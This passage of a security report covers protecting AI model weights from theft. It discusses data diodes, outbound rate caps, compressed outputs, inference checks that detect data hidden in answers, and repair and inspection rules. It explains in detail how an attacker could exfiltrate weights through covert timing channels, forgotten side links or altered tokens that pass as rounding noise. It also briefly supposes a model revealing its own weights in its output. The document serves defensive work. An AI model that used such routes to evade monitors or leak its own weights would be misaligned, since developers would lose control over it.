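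A data diode that points out of the site does not prevent theft. OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026) gives speeds from 10 million to 10 billion bits per second, and at the top speed a terabyte of weights could leave in about 13 minutes. An outward diode therefore needs a rate cap as well. The operator could also use a diode inside the boundary to copy logs from the management network to a separate store. An attacker who took over a management controller could then send false entries but could not erase the old ones through the diode.

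### Why one-way links attract a return path

Most methods of sending files depend on acknowledgements, short replies that confirm each piece has arrived. If no reply comes, the sender sends the piece again. A diode blocks these replies, so a lost piece can't be recovered unless the sender has planned for the loss. OT Security Notes lists several remedies, including adding error-correcting codes and sending everything more than once.

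Suppose a link loses one block of data in 1,000, and a file has a million blocks. Sending the file once loses about 1,000 blocks. If the losses are independent, sending it twice loses about one, and sending it three times leaves roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance that any block is missing. Three copies take three times as long to send. Losses often happen in clusters, for instance when the receiving computer falls behind, so it is better to leave a gap between the copies.

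*Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One Way Communication Systems* (2017) considers a low-security network that sends data to a high-security one. A one-way fibre leaks nothing but is unreliable. A filter that lets only acknowledgements back makes the link reliable but creates a covert channel, because a malicious program on the secure side can send information out by varying when it acknowledges each piece of data. Even with a buffer added to the filter, a large covert channel remains. If a program could hide one bit in each acknowledgement, a link with 1,000 acknowledgements a second would leak a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second.

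Repairs create the same pressure. When a transfer fails, the engineer wants to query the receiving machine to find out what went wrong. To restart a crashed server from another room, the engineer has to send commands in one direction and receive an image of the screen in the other. A diode allows only one of these, so during a long outage somebody will probably suggest a temporary cable. They might also suggest adding a second diode that points the other way. Each diode would still work as specified, but together they would form a two-way connection, so the assessor has to look at all the diodes on the plan together.

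### RAND's design for secure inference

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a purpose-built site that would protect trained models at Security Level 5. The site would be used only for inference, which means running finished models. It has to take in questions and send out answers, so it can't be one-way as a whole. RAND divides it into strictly separate parts, uses diodes, and adds protocols for communication between the parts. Engineers would check those protocols and other critical components with formal methods, which mathematically prove that a design meets its specification. RAND also wants each component to have as few features as possible, down to its circuits.

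RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for many users. It recommends sites built this way for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software alone would rule out most research, since people who train models change their code constantly.

RAND also says that developers could build these sites today with proven technology, although in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach Security Level 5. The narrower task probably explains much of the difference, because a site used only to answer questions needs far fewer connections than a company that trains models. Nobody has built one yet, though, and RAND asks developers to start on detailed plans and prototypes. Even a proof that a protocol is correct can't reveal a modem that somebody left off the plan.

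### Capping what leaves

An outbound rate cap limits how much data can leave through a link, even if an attacker controls every server behind it. If the cap is R bits per second, at most R × T bits can leave in T seconds. A model's weights are much larger than its written answers, so a cap might prevent theft of the weights without interfering with the model's work.

In a 2024 proposal for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt considered whether this could work for a model with paying customers. He argued that a developer's best model would probably not generate vastly more tokens in its lifetime than it has parameters. If customers used it much more than that, the developer would have had good reason to spend more on training a better model.

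His example is a future 100-terabyte model that writes a short book for each of the world's eight billion people. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes in total, a tenth of the size of the weights. That rate was optimistic. In an experiment reported with the proposal, compression got below 1 bit per token but seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights.

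Greenblatt thought there was about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. He stressed that he was not a security expert. In a later note, Redwood Research called the idea somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models. Models had also started to produce long chains of reasoning before answering, but most of that text can stay inside the data centre.

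He also suggested regularly rearranging the weights in ways that don't change how the model behaves. Pieces stolen at different times would not fit together unless the thief could undo each rearrangement. This would be most useful against a slow leak, which would span many rearrangements.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, from May 2025, reports that the company had begun to cap the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold its weights. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own security standard, and its numbering doesn't match RAND's. The company's security software could also block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and aimed to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed.

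A side benefit of the controls was that Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems before it could limit the flow. In the accompanying report, Anthropic says it may eventually have to move its weights to air-gapped networks, and that the caps help it prepare. The standard covers criminals and ordinary insiders but excludes state attackers who target the company specifically.

Thiergart and colleagues want a stricter version at SL5. Their draft applies SC-7(10), NIST's control on preventing exfiltration, to the boundary of the Weight Enclave. It requires hardware to enforce the cap, so an attacker who takes over the software can't raise it, and the cap still works if nobody notices the attack. The draft assumes that the protected models are much larger than anything that needs to leave, and calls for other controls where they aren't. It doesn't set a number for the cap, which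 remains an open question.

A low cap will be inconvenient, and the draft suggests several ways to work within it. Researchers can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or combine results before sending them out. The protected model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which a weaker model in the wider air-gapped network would then carry out. Much less data would leave the enclave, but the plan may itself be a short, valuable document, which a cap can't protect.

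### Counting every way out

A cap on the main link is useful only if the operator counts the other links too. For weights of M bits that have to stay safe for T seconds, and a thief who can compress them c times, the rule is:

R(main) + R(side links) ≤ M / (c × T)

For the terabyte model used earlier, with sevenfold compression and a two-year target, the combined rate of all outbound links has to stay below about 18,000 bits per second. Suppose the operator caps the main link at that rate but forgets one switch console that a thief can reach from outside. The total is then about 110,000 bits per second, and the time needed to steal the weights falls from two years to four months. If the forgotten link is a management port running at full speed, the theft could take 19 minutes.

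Data can also leave on disks. Thiergart and colleagues use encrypted disks for transfers that exceed the cap. One full terabyte disk a month averages about 3 million bits per second, or 170 times the cap. Encryption protects the data if a disk is lost, but not from a thief who chose what went on the disk and has the key. Somebody has to check the contents before encryption and keep a count of the disks.

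The operator should also leave a margin, since a thief might compress the data more than sevenfold. Even a cap of 18,000 bits per second lets 194 megabytes leave each day. At that rate, a one-megabyte research document would take about seven and a half minutes to send.

### Making legitimate output smaller

Compressing the answers that leave a site lets the operator set a lower cap on outgoing data. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested several ways to do this. All of them require a weaker model outside the boundary, which the operator must be willing to lose. Both sides of the boundary use this model to predict the text, so only the less predictable parts need many bits.

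When the researchers had a model shorten its answer before compressing it, the result was about 3 percent of the original size. At roughly four characters per token, a cap of 18,000 bits per second allows about 560 tokens of plain text a second. If answers were reduced to 3 percent of their size, the same cap would allow the equivalent of nearly 19,000 tokens a second. That could serve a few hundred people at once, which is plenty for a research team but far too few for a popular chatbot.

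The paper's title refers to a more extreme method, in which the small model outside attempts a problem and then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The large model inside answers each question with one bit. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because a copy of the small model can run inside and generate the same questions.

The researchers tried this on problems that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. With ten one-bit answers, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of them on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. Those ten bits are 0.06 to 0.4 percent of the size of a full answer.

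The ten bits helped less than these figures suggest. In a comparison test, Haiku answered its own questions and did almost as well, despite receiving nothing from the larger model. Opus's answers added about nine percentage points on geometry problems and less than six on each of the other seven sets. On two of those seven, Haiku did better without them. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the small model more chances to work on the problems. The brief rewrites are the more useful result for an operator choosing a cap today.

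### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who controls a model's server can also hide stolen data in its ordinary answers by changing a word here and there. A cap on the server's output limits how much data can leave this way but doesn't detect the altered answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a check to identify them.

A language model picks each token partly at random, starting from a number called a seed. If a second, trusted computer has the same model, question and seed, it can work out which token the model should have picked each time. If a server changes words to hide data, its tokens won't match. Tiny rounding differences between computers also sometimes change a token, so a thief can hide a little data by making changes that look like rounding differences.

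On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited the data a thief could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. The paper gives a false alarm rate below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another, a difference that would matter a lot to the staff following up the alarms. On a server that sends out about a terabyte a day, the check raises the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from one day to more than 200. The sevenfold compression assumed above would cut 200 days to about a month, so the check works best together with a cap.

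It also needs a verification computer that the attacker hasn't reached, and it covers only text that the model generates. It can't verify the output of a switch console, for example, because that output has no seed to check against. The check also doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights in its normal output, because the trusted computer would produce the same text. It therefore defends much better against a hacked server than against the AI system itself.

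### When something breaks

Repairs are the hardest case because they require things that an air gap keeps out. A technician arrives with a new part and a laptop, and may want to use the debug port. At a small site this might happen a few times a year. Guo and Tomlinson say that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed server can halt a training run that has been going for weeks.

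If staff follow every rule on 999 of every 1,000 repair visits, at least one lapse in a year is almost certain with hourly visits. The chance is about 31 percent with daily visits and about 5 percent with weekly ones, although a long weekly visit to many machines probably gives more room for mistakes than a short visit.

Staff can visit less often if the software can work around failed machines, which Guo and Tomlinson consider necessary at this scale anyway. If one tray fails each day at a site with 100 racks like the one described earlier (1,800 compute trays), weekly repairs leave three or four trays out of use on average. That is about 0.2 percent of the site, a small loss given that weekly repairs require six-sevenths fewer visits than daily repairs would. A failed cooling pump can't wait a week, so the operator needs spares on site and an emergency procedure that staff have practised.

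Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people to be present throughout each visit to a Red Zone. They also want two people to approve critical operations on the protected models. NIST suggests rotating such pairs to make collusion harder. The second person needs to understand the work, because a guard who can't recognise a debug port won't notice someone using it.

Anthropic has a comparable rule for digital access. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. An operator could apply the same rule to consoles and management controllers. Automatic expiry would also end the sessions that engineers leave open when they unplug.

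Redwood Research's proposal has stricter rules for the building, which would have one entrance. Staff would work in groups of five who watch one another. Guards would search everyone on the way out, though Greenblatt notes that a scan might miss storage devices that contain no metal. Nothing except people would leave, so broken parts would have to stay, which could be a problem if the manufacturer wants them back before it honours a warranty. A failed board may still hold data, so the purchase contract should let the operator keep or destroy broken parts.

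All these rules slow repairs, and a manager who is losing money by the hour will want exceptions. Comer and Young avoid some of this conflict by designing a site that can tolerate interruptions. An operator that has promised its researchers constant service will find the rules much harder to keep.

### How much inspections can find

Supervision won't catch a device that was already inside a part on delivery. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want operators to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis.

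Nobody can afford to do this to every machine all the time, so operators will have to rely partly on random checks. The formula used earlier for hidden transmitters also gives the chance P of finding at least one device that someone has tampered with:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If someone has tampered with 1 percent of the devices, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If someone has tampered with only one device in 10,000, 300 checks have about a 3 percent chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰). At a site with 10,000 devices, one of which has been tampered with, staff would have to open 9,500 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

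If inspectors recognise only half of the bad devices they examine, the chance that 300 checks find at least one falls from 95 percent to 78 percent. The share they recognise depends on how closely they look. MIRI thinks inspectors could check the outside of most of a site's equipment, but opening a server means shutting it down. An X-ray can show whether a part differs from its official design. Fully dismantling a part destroys it, and MIRI isn't sure that even this would favour the inspectors over an attacker who had tampered with the supply of parts.

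Random checks that find nothing are therefore good evidence that tampering is not widespread, but they could easily miss a single bad converter. Each check also creates a risk by giving somebody a reason to open a machine. The operator will probably get more from having two people who did not do the work inspect every spare when it arrives and every machine after a repair. The console servers, converters and diodes at the boundary are few enough to inspect every time.
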